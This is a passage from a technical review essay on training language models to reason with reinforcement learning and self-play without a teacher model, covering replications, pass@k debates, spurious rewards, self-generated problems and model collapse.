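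Limited evidence suggests that these short runs change a model very little internally. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compared the internal activations of four models trained by Zeng and colleagues, one Llama and three Qwen, with those of their base models. The similarity was at least 0.9998, where 1 means that the activations point in the same direction, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for distilled models. The researchers warn that they recorded this run less fully than their main one and that it supports no general conclusion about reinforcement learning. The prompts also tested safety, not mathematics.

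In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama improve more under reinforcement learning by changing the text it was trained on beforehand. They first trained Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B identically with GRPO. Qwen's responses grew steadily longer and more accurate. Llama tended to state an answer immediately and then repeat itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit, and its scores rose only slightly or fell.

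The researchers then mid-trained Llama on different 20-billion-token datasets and repeated the same reinforcement learning after each. MegaMath-Web-Pro, a collection of mathematical web pages, led to large gains. Another collection, FineMath-4plus, hardly helped, and the model went back to repeating itself. When long reasoning traces made up a tenth of the data, final scores rose further but training became unstable. Adding short worked solutions to the web pages didn't help unless the mixture also included a little instruction-following data. The benefits often didn't show in tests until after reinforcement learning, so a developer can't easily tell in advance whether a base model is ready for it.

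In the full version, with 220 billion tokens of mid-training, the Llama models matched Qwen2.5 models of the same size after reinforcement learning. This repair depended on teacher models, since the long traces came from DeepSeek-R1 through the Open-R1 dataset and some of the chat data came from GPT-4. For the largest web collection, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model graded sample pages and rewrote the selected text. But training on web pages alone, with no long traces, still turned a failing run into a working one. Developers with a poor base model can apparently improve it a lot with better mathematical text, provided they have a decent model to clean up that text.

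### A trillion parameters, and the frontier in 2026

The outside replications of 2025 used models of up to 32 billion parameters. Tang and colleagues trained a model with a trillion parameters, 63 billion of which are used for each token, on 320 Nvidia H200 chips. Several of these researchers work at Ant Group, which also makes the base model, so their work is better described as a second company repeating the method than as an outside replication.

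The first stage of reinforcement learning used no example traces and brought the model to 84.2% on the 2026 AIME. The team then collected the model's shortest correct traces, had it cut redundant passages from them, and fine-tuned the original base model on the edited traces. More reinforcement learning raised the score to 92.5%, or 93.2% with a longer context. In the later stages, a Qwen model was used to check answers against the answer key, because simple rules could no longer handle the variety of correct forms.

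The size of the base model mattered a great deal. A smaller model from the same family, with 104 billion parameters, got the same first-stage training and reached 72% on AIME 2024 after 5,200 steps, while the larger model reached 89% after 3,600. Tang and colleagues also found that the smaller model's training collapsed without a penalty for drifting from the reference copy, although Hu's group and Yu's had both gotten good results without one. The recipe transfers, but developers will probably need some time to adapt it to their own models and software.

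The 50% that made news in March 2025 would now be a poor score. In Tang and colleagues' July 2026 comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 98.3% on the 2026 AIME and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98.2%. These scores are so close to 100% that the exam can no longer show whether a model has caught up. The gap is clearer on harder tests. On the February 2026 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, the best version of the trillion-parameter model scored 81.0%, while GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 96.7%. On IMOAnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems with short answers, it scored 75.5% against GPT-5.5's 91.4%.

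We can't attribute that gap to the lack of a teacher, because the models also differ in base model, data and computing power. The same model beat MiniMax M2.7, a commercial Chinese model, on both harder tests. All seven benchmarks are mathematical, so they don't show how a model trained this way would compare on large software projects or scientific work.

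## Experiments on whether reinforcement learning adds ability or draws it out

The replications can't show whether reinforcement learning takes a model beyond what its pretraining allows, because a higher exam score could come from a new ability or from more reliable use of an old one. To tell these apart, researchers compare a model's pass@k before and after training, which is the share of problems it solves in at least one of k attempts. If the base model solves a problem once in 200 attempts and the trained model solves it every time, training made an existing ability more reliable.

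### Where the base model catches up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known comparison of base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. For mathematics, they used models that other groups had trained from Llama-3.1-8B and from Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, including the DAPO model. They gave the trained and base models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem in six sets, from school word problems to AIME 2024. They also tested models on programming and on problems with pictures, but those models had been trained from instruction-tuned versions rather than base models.

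The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then pulled ahead. On Minerva, one of the mathematics sets, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the trained model started with a lead of nearly 30 points, but the base model eventually overtook it.

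One score can rise while the other falls. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. Training raises the success rate on eight of them to 60%, but the habits it reinforces replace the method needed for the other two, whose success rate drops to zero.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 48% |
| 8 | 34% | 80% |
| 32 | 81% | 80% |
| 128 | nearly 100% | 80% |

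The base model overtakes at 32 attempts. A customer who wants one answer should still prefer the trained model by a wide margin.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. Most of the improvement came early and most of the loss came late:

| Training steps | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
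| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Three of the six algorithms compared matched or slightly exceeded the base model at 256 attempts, scoring 69.2 to 69.7%. The evidence that training failed to widen the set of solvable problems is therefore stronger than the evidence that it necessarily shrinks the set. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model failed on four that the base model could solve and solved one that the base model could not.

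This method could count lucky guesses as successes. With 1,024 attempts at an AIME problem, blind guessing would produce the right answer at least once about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues removed 12 problems that the model could sometimes guess without working through them, and found the same pattern in the other 18. They also read the base model's working on the hardest problems it had solved, and found a valid solution for five of the six they could judge. The sample is small, but guessing doesn't seem to explain the result.

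By contrast, a distilled model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on R1's traces solved substantially more problems than its base model, however many attempts both got. So a teacher can apparently give a small model solutions that reinforcement learning doesn't find. R1 was DeepSeek's own model, much larger than the student and improved with reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show that a developer needs someone else's teacher.

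Even if the base model does limit what reinforcement learning can achieve, the trained models are still far below that limit. After 450 training steps, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 28% of the test problems in one attempt, while its base model could solve 69% when given 256 attempts at each. A developer that trained the model to solve all of that 69% reliably would more than double its score without adding any ability in Yue's sense, but none of the six algorithms came close to this.

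### Longer training

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change their results, and Nvidia's ProRL is the best-known attempt to find out. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), ordinary training stalls after a few hundred steps because the penalty for drifting from a fixed reference copy of the model comes to dominate. ProRL periodically updates the copy, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero, and restarts the optimizer. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), ProRL's developers claim that prolonged training can make some problems solvable that the base model could not solve even with extensive sampling.

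*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a companion report by the same researchers, Liu, Diao and colleagues, shows why it's hard to apply this to a rival without a teacher. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on some 136,000 tasks in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. DeepSeek had already fine-tuned that model on R1's traces, so the run doesn't meet even grade 1. Scores on a single attempt rose by about 15 points in mathematics, 14 in programming and 55 on the puzzles, but part of the puzzle gain came from learning to put answers in the right tags. The report contains no pass@k comparison.

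The model often made no progress on the harder puzzle categories. Liu and colleagues attributed this to missing reasoning skills or background knowledge, and thought more fine-tuning data might be necessary. Longer training helps a model make better use of the skills and knowledge it already has, but it didn't supply the missing ones.

### Tasks with known ingredients

When an ordinary base model produces a solution that seems new, nobody can be sure it wasn't in the pretraining text. Some researchers have therefore invented tasks whose components they control.

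Yuan, Chen and colleagues (*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, 2025) used made-up functions that transform strings of letters. They first taught a model what each function does, then used reinforcement learning on problems that apply one function to the result of another. The model learned to handle pairs of functions it had not seen together and chains longer than any in training. The skill also carried over to a different task once the model knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these gains. Reinforcement learning on single functions didn't teach the model to combine them either, so the training problems had to require combining functions. Yuan and colleagues think the pessimistic pass@k results come from tests that the base model already does well on when given enough attempts, which leaves little room to show new ability.

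Abdulsalam and colleagues controlled the pretraining as well. They trained a small transformer from scratch on a language of 20 symbols with rules for shortening strings. If *ae* shortens to *c*, and *bc* shortens to *a*, the model can turn *bae* into *a* in two steps. Pretraining contained only single-rule steps. During reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to a single symbol within 256 tokens, and on the harder problems, working step by step would have exceeded that limit.

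The pretrained model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts each, which puts its average success rate on them below roughly one in 11,000. After training, the model could solve problems of this kind within 16 attempts because it had learned to merge steps and write *bae → a* directly. Nobody had shown it merged steps, and the reward checked only the format and the final symbol.

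This result depends heavily on the token limit, though. With a higher limit, the pretrained model might have solved many of the same problems slowly, so the only clear gain from training is a set of shortcuts. Shortcuts are still useful, since much of mathematical skill consists of treating a familiar derivation as one step.

They then repeated the experiment on Qwen3-4B, using logic circuits with disguised gate names. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fit within the token limit and hardly any that exceeded it, even with 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts each. On seven of nine circuits, it also correctly applied a simplification that training had never demonstrated or required.

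In the string experiment, rejection sampling with self-fine-tuning improved faster than GRPO at first, then stalled. It trains on everything in a successful attempt, including invalid steps that happened to do no harm. GRPO also trains on the failed attempts. If an invalid step appears in two of four successful attempts and three of four failed ones, GRPO makes it less likely, whereas fine-tuning on the successes still trains the model to write it. A developer that has only rejection sampling may therefore get less reasoning ability from the same base model.

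The content of pretraining mattered too. When the pretraining text contained few shortening steps in a row, the model never reliably learned to merge them. Adding more shortening steps that weren't consecutive didn't help much. The model apparently needed to have seen steps carried out in sequence, even short sequences, and not just the individual rules.

### How far the dispute has narrowed

*Select and Improve* (2026) reports less encouraging results from experiments on chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts worked well if earlier fine-tuning had included two-part chains. Otherwise it produced no improvement, although the model could do each part separately. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan's result. A possible explanation is that Yuan's model practised on simple combinations, which it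 could probably solve occasionally, while this one had to start with long chains and may have had no successes to learn from.

Researchers seem to agree that practising skills separately is not enough. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training models on single data-structure operations did not reliably help them with sequences of operations. In *OMEGA* (2025), a study of mathematics problems, models that had mastered two skills individually usually failed when a solution needed both. Accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a different kind of strategy from those in training. This is probably the best evidence that reinforcement learning of this kind fails to supply some abilities.

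A developer can at least build the combinations into its training problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes joining two mathematics problems so that the answer to the first becomes part of the second. The table gives accuracy on chains of three, which were longer than any in training:

| Model size | Trained on ordinary problems | Trained with joined pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40% | 69% |
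| 8 billion | 46% | 74% |
| 14 billion | 70% | 80% |
| 30 billion | 58% | 78% |

These are large gains, and the developer can make the joined problems without a teacher's solutions. However, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, warn that researchers often confuse learning to combine skills with learning to cope with longer problems. Joined problems of this sort can't fully separate the two.

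The pass@k results also look less damning when researchers track individual problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Training made a fair number of them solvable, both in a validation set and in a separate benchmark. But as training continued, the model lost the ability to solve more and more other problems, so the total can fall even though the model has learned something new. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, the 256-attempt score on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's.

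*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise treats the losses as a separate problem to fix. Most of its proposed method's benefit came from keeping problems that the base model could solve only occasionally. If that holds for large models, the decline Yue and colleagues saw comes partly from the training recipe, and developers can reduce it.

Studies of the models' internals have produced conflicting results. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features whose link to reasoning was indistinguishable from zero early in training and clearly positive by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed which answers a model gives but did not reshape its internal representations of arithmetic errors. Both could be right, since a model might learn new ways to organise a solution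 while its arithmetic stays the same.

The dispute has narrowed. The string and circuit experiments make it hard to argue that reinforcement learning adds nothing, but they also depended on what the models had learned in earlier training. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that making each existing skill more reliable lets a model complete long chains of reasoning, much as in the ten-step example earlier. Researchers still disagree about whether a model must have seen some combinations of skills before it can learn others, and whether it can ever find a really new strategy. The controlled evidence also comes from small models. Yue's largest had 32 billion parameters, and Abdulsalam's had 4 billion.

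### Random rewards and memorised problems

Some of the gains in this literature may not measure reasoning at all. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were right. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty verifiers, random rewards raised accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse under the same treatment, and the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025.

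The effects of random rewards should cancel out, but they may still change the model because the limit on updates makes training drift towards whatever the model already tends to do, and this Qwen model tends to use a code-like style of working that suits mathematics.

Memorisation is another possible explanation. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark that the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that meaningless rewards push the model to retrieve stored answers. But a third group found that the limit on updates has too small an effect to explain the gains. It also saw improvements in models outside the Qwen family, so memorisation in Qwen can't be the full explanation either.

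The starting prompt also affects the results. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that the Qwen mathematics models are very sensitive to prompt format, and that omitting the usual instruction to put the answer in a box can shift the score before training. If training then merely makes up for a bad prompt, the model will look as if it has learned to reason. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers trained an OLMo-2 model on strings of random tokens, with rewards decided by coin toss. The outcome depended sharply on whether a mathematics instruction accompanied the tokens. They propose that the prompt draws out a useful behaviour, which some of the random updates happen to reinforce.

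These findings weaken claims that rest on a Qwen model's improvement on an old test. The six-test averages that Zeng and colleagues reported for Qwen include MATH-500, so part of those gains, and some of Qwen's apparent advantage over Llama, may come from memorization or formatting. The findings do much less to weaken Hu and colleagues' result on the newer AIME 2025 or the gains of Mistral-Small-24B.

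Possible memorisation also weakens Yue's side of the argument. Qwen2.5-7B solved 96% of MATH-500 in 256 attempts before any reinforcement learning, and if it had memorised some of those answers, this score overstates how well the base model could reason. The programming results are less likely to be affected, because they show the same pattern on problems from August 2024 to January 2025, many of them probably too recent for the pretraining data. New studies should include a run with random rewards and a test written after the base model's data was collected.

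### The habits a base model needs

Qwen also learns faster than Llama on program-generated puzzles, which contamination can't explain. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B identically on Countdown, the number game that TinyZero used. Both models did poorly at first, but after 250 steps Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

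Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits in the models' reasoning: checking a result, backtracking from a failed approach, setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen already showed all four more often than Llama. Even the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama rarely backtracked, so size alone had not produced the habit.

To test whether the habits caused the difference, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown traces that displayed them, and fine-tuned Llama on these before reinforcement learning. Llama then matched or exceeded Qwen. Traces with the right habits but wrong answers worked as well as correct ones. Llama scored only about 30 to 35% when the traces were the same length but filled with placeholder tokens, so writing more did not help by itself.

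They also tried a version that didn't depend on Countdown examples. They used a larger Qwen model to pick out mathematical web pages containing the habits and rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers. After further pretraining on just 8.3 million tokens of this text, Llama improved as much as Qwen, while a control set without the habits led to little progress. One possible source of Qwen's own habits is text generated by other companies' models.

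Both fixes used a teacher, but it doesn't seem to need to be very good, since wrong solutions were enough. A developer could instead have people write the examples, or prompt its own larger model to check its work and backtrack. However, Countdown needs almost no mathematical knowledge, so the few million tokens that are enough for it may not be enough for olympiad problems. OctoThinker used over 20,000 times as much text to bring Llama up to Qwen's level on mathematics.

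### A rival's base model

Losing access to a teacher doesn't seem to put a hard limit on how well a rival with a strong base model can do on reasoning problems with checkable answers. The base model already solves many of these problems occasionally, and training can make it solve them reliably. Training can probably also extend its ability somewhat on problems that require combining skills. The rival has to find good problems and avoid training so long that the model loses solutions, which takes engineering and computing power but not a frontier model's outputs. A teacher would help most on problems that need an approach the rival's model never tries.

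A rival with a weak base model is in a worse position. If the model lacks only the habit of checking its work, a small set of examples may be enough to get training started, and limits on large-scale collection of outputs would do little to stop the rival from getting them. Missing knowledge is much harder to make up. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that a model needed some exposure to unusual contexts in pretraining before it could apply its reasoning to them. With the same computing power, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest unfamiliar tasks. This rival would have to spend much of its budget on better pretraining text before reinforcement learning helped much, and a teacher's worked solutions would save it the most at that stage.

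## Self-play and problems the model writes for itself

During reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing more from problems it always solves, so its developer needs harder ones. The developer can ask a frontier model for them if it has access to one, pay people to write them, or have its own model write them. Researchers call it self-play when a model, or copies of it, both sets the tasks and attempts them.

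A model that writes its own problems may produce trivial, repetitive or meaningless ones, and it may not have the correct answers. How well self-play works depends mostly on where those answers come from.

### Code puzzles checked by a Python interpreter

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, got their answers by running code. Each task consists of a program, an input and the output. The model has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write the program from a short description and several examples. For the first two kinds of task, one round goes like this:

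1. The model sees a few of its earlier tasks and writes a new program and input that should differ from them.
2. Python runs the program twice. Programs that crash, use blocked packages or give two different outputs drop out. For the rest, the output completes the answer key.
3. The same model attempts the task several times, and Python checks each answer.
4. The model earns a reward for each correct answer. It also earns a reward for having proposed the task, which depends on the share $s$ of attempts that succeeded:

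$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1\\ 1-s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

5. Training updates the model on both rewards.

The paper describes this reward as favouring moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the highest reward to the hardest task the model can still sometimes solve. A task solved once in eight attempts gets 0.875, and one solved half the time gets 0.5. The only task the researchers supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged.

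The table compares the results with those of models trained on human-written problems:

| Model | Starting point | Human-written problems | Code | Maths | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-7B | 8,500 | 54.0 | 38.5 | 46.3 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
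| CodeR1 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |

Zhao and colleagues claim that Absolute Zero beats every model trained on human-written problems by at least 1.8 points on the combined average. This is true of the version that started from the Coder model, but the version that started from the ordinary base model scores below Open-Reasoner-Zero. In mathematics alone, the best model trained on human-written problems scored 45.8, well above both versions of Absolute Zero. Still, the Coder version gained 15 points in mathematics without practising on any mathematics problems, so code puzzles seem to draw out a good deal of general reasoning.

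The gains grew with the size of the Coder model, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gain was only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 for SimpleRL-Zoo. Training the model to propose better tasks had a fairly small effect. The average fell by 1.4 points when the researchers only prompted the model for tasks and trained it as a solver, and by 3 points when they stopped showing it earlier tasks that its new ones should differ from.

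### Games, documents and software bugs

Games provide a result without anyone having to write a problem. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had models play noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (which uses three cards) and a simple negotiation game against themselves, then tested them on mathematics and general reasoning.

In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the model reads a passage from a document and writes a question that the passage answers. The same model then tries to answer the question without seeing the passage. The model gets the most reward for writing a question when half the attempts to answer it succeed. The solver therefore faces questions about things it may not know, and the reference answers come from human-written text.

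| Starting model | SPIRAL, average before and after | SPICE, average before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 → 44.5 | 35.8 → 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 → 49.6 | 43.0 → 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 25.8 → 33.8 | 20.5 → 32.4 |

The two projects used different sets of tests and different versions of OctoThinker, so the columns don't show which method is better.

Training on poker alone raised the smallest model in the table to 43.4. A three-card game can't teach much mathematics, so the training probably drew out habits the model already had, such as working through cases one by one. Training against an opponent that moved at random made performance collapse, so not just any reward would have worked. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained only two points.

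Neither project shows how self-play compares with reinforcement learning on human-written problems. Liu, Yu and colleagues compared self-play with fine-tuning on 25,000 game transcripts by a larger Qwen model, which took Qwen3-4B-Base to 39.7. Liu, Jin and colleagues claim to beat standard RLVR, but the baselines they list are the untrained model, two other self-play systems, and a version in which a fixed 32-billion-parameter Qwen model writes the questions. The last comparison bears on distillation because the small model learned more from its own questions, which got harder as it improved, than from those of a much stronger model.

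Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) provide a direct comparison for software in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*. They give a model real code repositories with their dependencies installed. In one role, the model works out how to run the tests, plants a bug and weakens the tests so they no longer catch it. An automatic check confirms that the original code passes, that the bug makes tests fail, and that every changed file contributes to the bug. In the other role, the model has to repair the code, with the removed tests as its only specification. Failed repairs become new bugs to fix.

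Wei and colleagues started with Meta's Code World Model after fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning. Self-play added 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two tests made from real software issues. For comparison, they also trained the same model in the same repositories on issue descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. The self-play version scored higher throughout training, although it had never trained on issues described in ordinary language. People wrote the code in the repositories, but a rival can download millions of them.

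When simply told to plant a bug, the model made superficial one-line changes that taught it little. The researchers got better bugs by telling it to delete whole pieces of code or undo past changes from the project's history. *SWE-growth* (2026), a later system, is based on the criticism that a valid bug isn't necessarily a useful one, and it reintroduces a teacher model to help choose the tasks.

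### When the model also supplies the answer key

An interpreter can't check answers to most mathematical questions written in ordinary language. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses no outside checks. It trains two copies of a base model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers each one many times, and treats the Solver's most common answer as correct. Qwen3-4B-Base gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 7.5 in general reasoning, and the 8-billion-parameter version gained 3.8 points in general reasoning after three rounds. These gains are measured against the base models, so they don't show what a developer would lose by giving up human-written problems.

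Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a 2025 method, uses the same kind of vote on questions that people wrote, but the model doesn't get the answers. TTRL more than doubled Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024. But random rewards have also improved that model, so it's hard to say how much of the gain came from the votes.

Suppose a model answers a question ten times, and the most common answer becomes its training label. If six answers are right and the other four are wrong in different ways, the label is correct, and training pushes the model towards ten out of ten. But if three are right and five contain the same sign error, training rewards the error, and more of the next ten answers will contain it. Training this way makes a model more consistent, which helps only as long as its most common answer is usually right.

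In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for ten rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base to see how long the model would keep improving. Its average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 46.2 to 49.1 by round three, then fell to 34.6 by round ten.

Using GPT-5.6-Sol as a judge, the researchers found that the share of the Challenger's questions that were valid fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five. R-Zero's filter made this worse. It keeps questions on which between 30% and 80% of the answers agree, since these should be moderately hard. But a question with a missing condition also gets scattered answers, which is probably why only 28% of the questions that passed the filter in round five were valid. Even on the valid questions, the majority answer was right only about 2% of the time by round ten.

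To test whether the bad questions were causing the decline, Li and colleagues trained the model on two versions of the same 1,273 questions. One version kept 507 invalid questions, and in the other GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired them. The final average was 46.5 with the invalid questions and 49.9 with the repaired ones. Bad questions therefore explain part of the decline, but the questions had also become repetitive. By round five, three types of question made up about 60% of a sample. R-Zero penalises repeated wording, but the Challenger could mostly avoid the penalty by asking for the same calculation in different words. *R-Diverse* (2026) calls this "diversity illusion" and treats it as a main cause of collapse.

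The collapse isn't inevitable. When Li and colleagues first taught the Solver to reject invalid questions and used a frozen copy of the base model to spot repeats, the score reached its highest point, 51.9, in round ten. The labels for that initial training came from GPT-5.6-Sol, though a developer could have people write them. In *Learning What to Practice* (2026), a similar system's score fell much less, from a peak of 69.5% in round three to 68.0% in round seven, while the accuracy of the majority-vote labels fell from 83% to 65% over the first five rounds. Recording the model's errors and having it practise on them raised the peak to 72.3%, but the score still slipped after round five.

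A developer can also train a separate grader. For DeepSeekMath-V2, a 2025 model that writes proofs in ordinary language, DeepSeek first trained a grader on proofs that human experts had scored. It then rewarded the prover according to the grader's scores. As the prover improved, DeepSeek ran the grader many times on difficult new proofs and used the combined verdicts to train the grader further. The finished model reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. This is much stronger evidence for self-made verification than R-Zero's results, but the grader started from human judgment, and a rival would have to pay for similar expertise in each new field.

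### Model collapse and filtered data

"Model collapse", sometimes cited as a reason why training on a model's own text can't work, is best known from experiments in a 2024 *Nature* paper by Shumailov and colleagues. They trained each generation of a language model on text written by the previous one, without checking the text or selecting the better parts. Rare content disappeared first, and later generations produced increasingly garbled text. The damage was much milder when the researchers kept a tenth of the original data.

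Part of this is due to chance in sampling. If an expression appears in one text in 1,000 and the developer samples 1,000 texts, the chance that none contains it is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. In that case, the next model never sees the expression and is unlikely to produce it. Errors also accumulate from one model to the next because nothing removes them.

In rejection sampling or Absolute Zero, a checker such as Python or an answer key removes most wrong results before the model trains on them, so errors have little chance to build up. But the checker doesn't bring back rare methods. If nine in ten correct solutions use algebra and one uses geometry, a filter that accepts both does nothing to keep the geometric method from disappearing. Yue and colleagues saw a similar narrowing even with accurate rewards.

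R-Zero's filter removes questions but adds no outside information about which answers are right, so both problems apply to R-Zero. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, cites one systematic study that found self-play collapses unless the developer controls what enters the training set and ties the reward to something outside the model. The results above fit that finding reasonably well.

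### What Go had that language lacks

AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 program, reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi by playing itself, with only the rules as input. The rules determine the winner automatically and without error. Because the opponent is always about equally strong, wins and losses both remain common, and the program can keep learning from them. AlphaZero also searched ahead before each move, which gave its network better moves to imitate than it would have picked without search.

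SPIRAL applies some of AlphaZero's self-play approach to language models. In self-play, its models kept winning 50 to 52% of their games. A model trained against a fixed Gemini opponent went from winning none to winning 62.5%, and its reasoning scores levelled off as it learned to exploit that opponent's weaknesses. AlphaZero only had to improve at the game it was playing, whereas SPIRAL's models are trained on poker with the aim of improving their mathematics, which nothing in the game rewards.

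Wei and colleagues use a thought experiment to point to another difference. A person who could only interact with a Python interpreter might learn every detail of Python, but not what real codebases contain, because that doesn't follow from the language's rules in the way that everything worth knowing about Go follows from its rules. This is why their system works in real repositories and SPICE works from documents. *Dr. Zero* (2026) similarly lets its models use a search engine.

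Formal mathematics is perhaps the closest to Go, since a computer can check every proof. But while any game of Go is useful practice, a model can keep proving theorems forever without proving anything useful.

### Longer runs in 2026

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with Lean, a formal language for proofs. They started from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, and gave it 3,323 theorems to prove, most translated from existing mathematics problems. For each theorem the model hadn't yet proved, one copy of it wrote an easier, related theorem for practice. Another copy, which stayed frozen, scored these practice theorems for relevance and clarity. The run produced over 6 billion tokens, far more than earlier work of this kind.

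After 6.3 million attempts, the model had proved more of the theorems than a related 671-billion-parameter model could in four tries each. That comparison favors the small model, which had made about 1,900 attempts per theorem, counting practice attempts, and had trained on the test theorems. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same theorems is a fairer comparison, and the researchers estimate that self-play would eventually prove 7% more. Self-play also proved almost a tenth of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never proved, though it made twice as many attempts.

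The practice theorems helped only when the model could see an unsolved target while writing them. Without one, it produced plenty of difficult theorems but did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Without the scorer, more than 80% of the practice theorems ended up as long strings of alternatives joined by "or", which were hard enough to earn a reward, but the model learned little from them. Human-written problems still served as the targets, and the model's own problems were intermediate steps towards them.

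Self-play has matched training on human-written problems in at least one well-controlled comparison, on software bugs. It hasn't clearly done so in mathematics. Absolute Zero trails the best models trained on human-written problems, and Bailey and colleagues used self-play in addition to such problems, not in place of them. The mathematical experiments also used models with at most 14 billion parameters, and gains at that size may not carry over to a model that has already had months of reinforcement learning.

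Some of these systems also rely on outside models. *Socratic-Zero* (2025) describes its method as "data-free" in the title but keeps a fixed teacher model in the training loop. Bailey and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to discard theorems that were impossible to prove because of translation errors, and GPT-4.1 mini to write 2,048 examples that taught the scorer its output format. A rival could do both jobs with its own models or a few weeks of human work. Socratic-Zero's teacher would be harder to replace because the method depends on it in every round.

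## Frontier model text already in the pretraining data

Nearly all the base models described so far were pretrained on a large part of the web. People have been posting chatbot answers there since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and long reasoning traces since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. A developer that uses no teacher in post-training may therefore still benefit from one, because its base model was pretrained on the teacher's text from the web. If that text accounts for much of the trained models' reasoning ability, reinforcement learning contributed less to the successes of teacher-free training than it seems to have.

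### What DeepSeek disclosed

During *Nature*'s peer review of the R1 paper, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). They acknowledged that the base model had been trained on whatever AI-generated text was already on the web.

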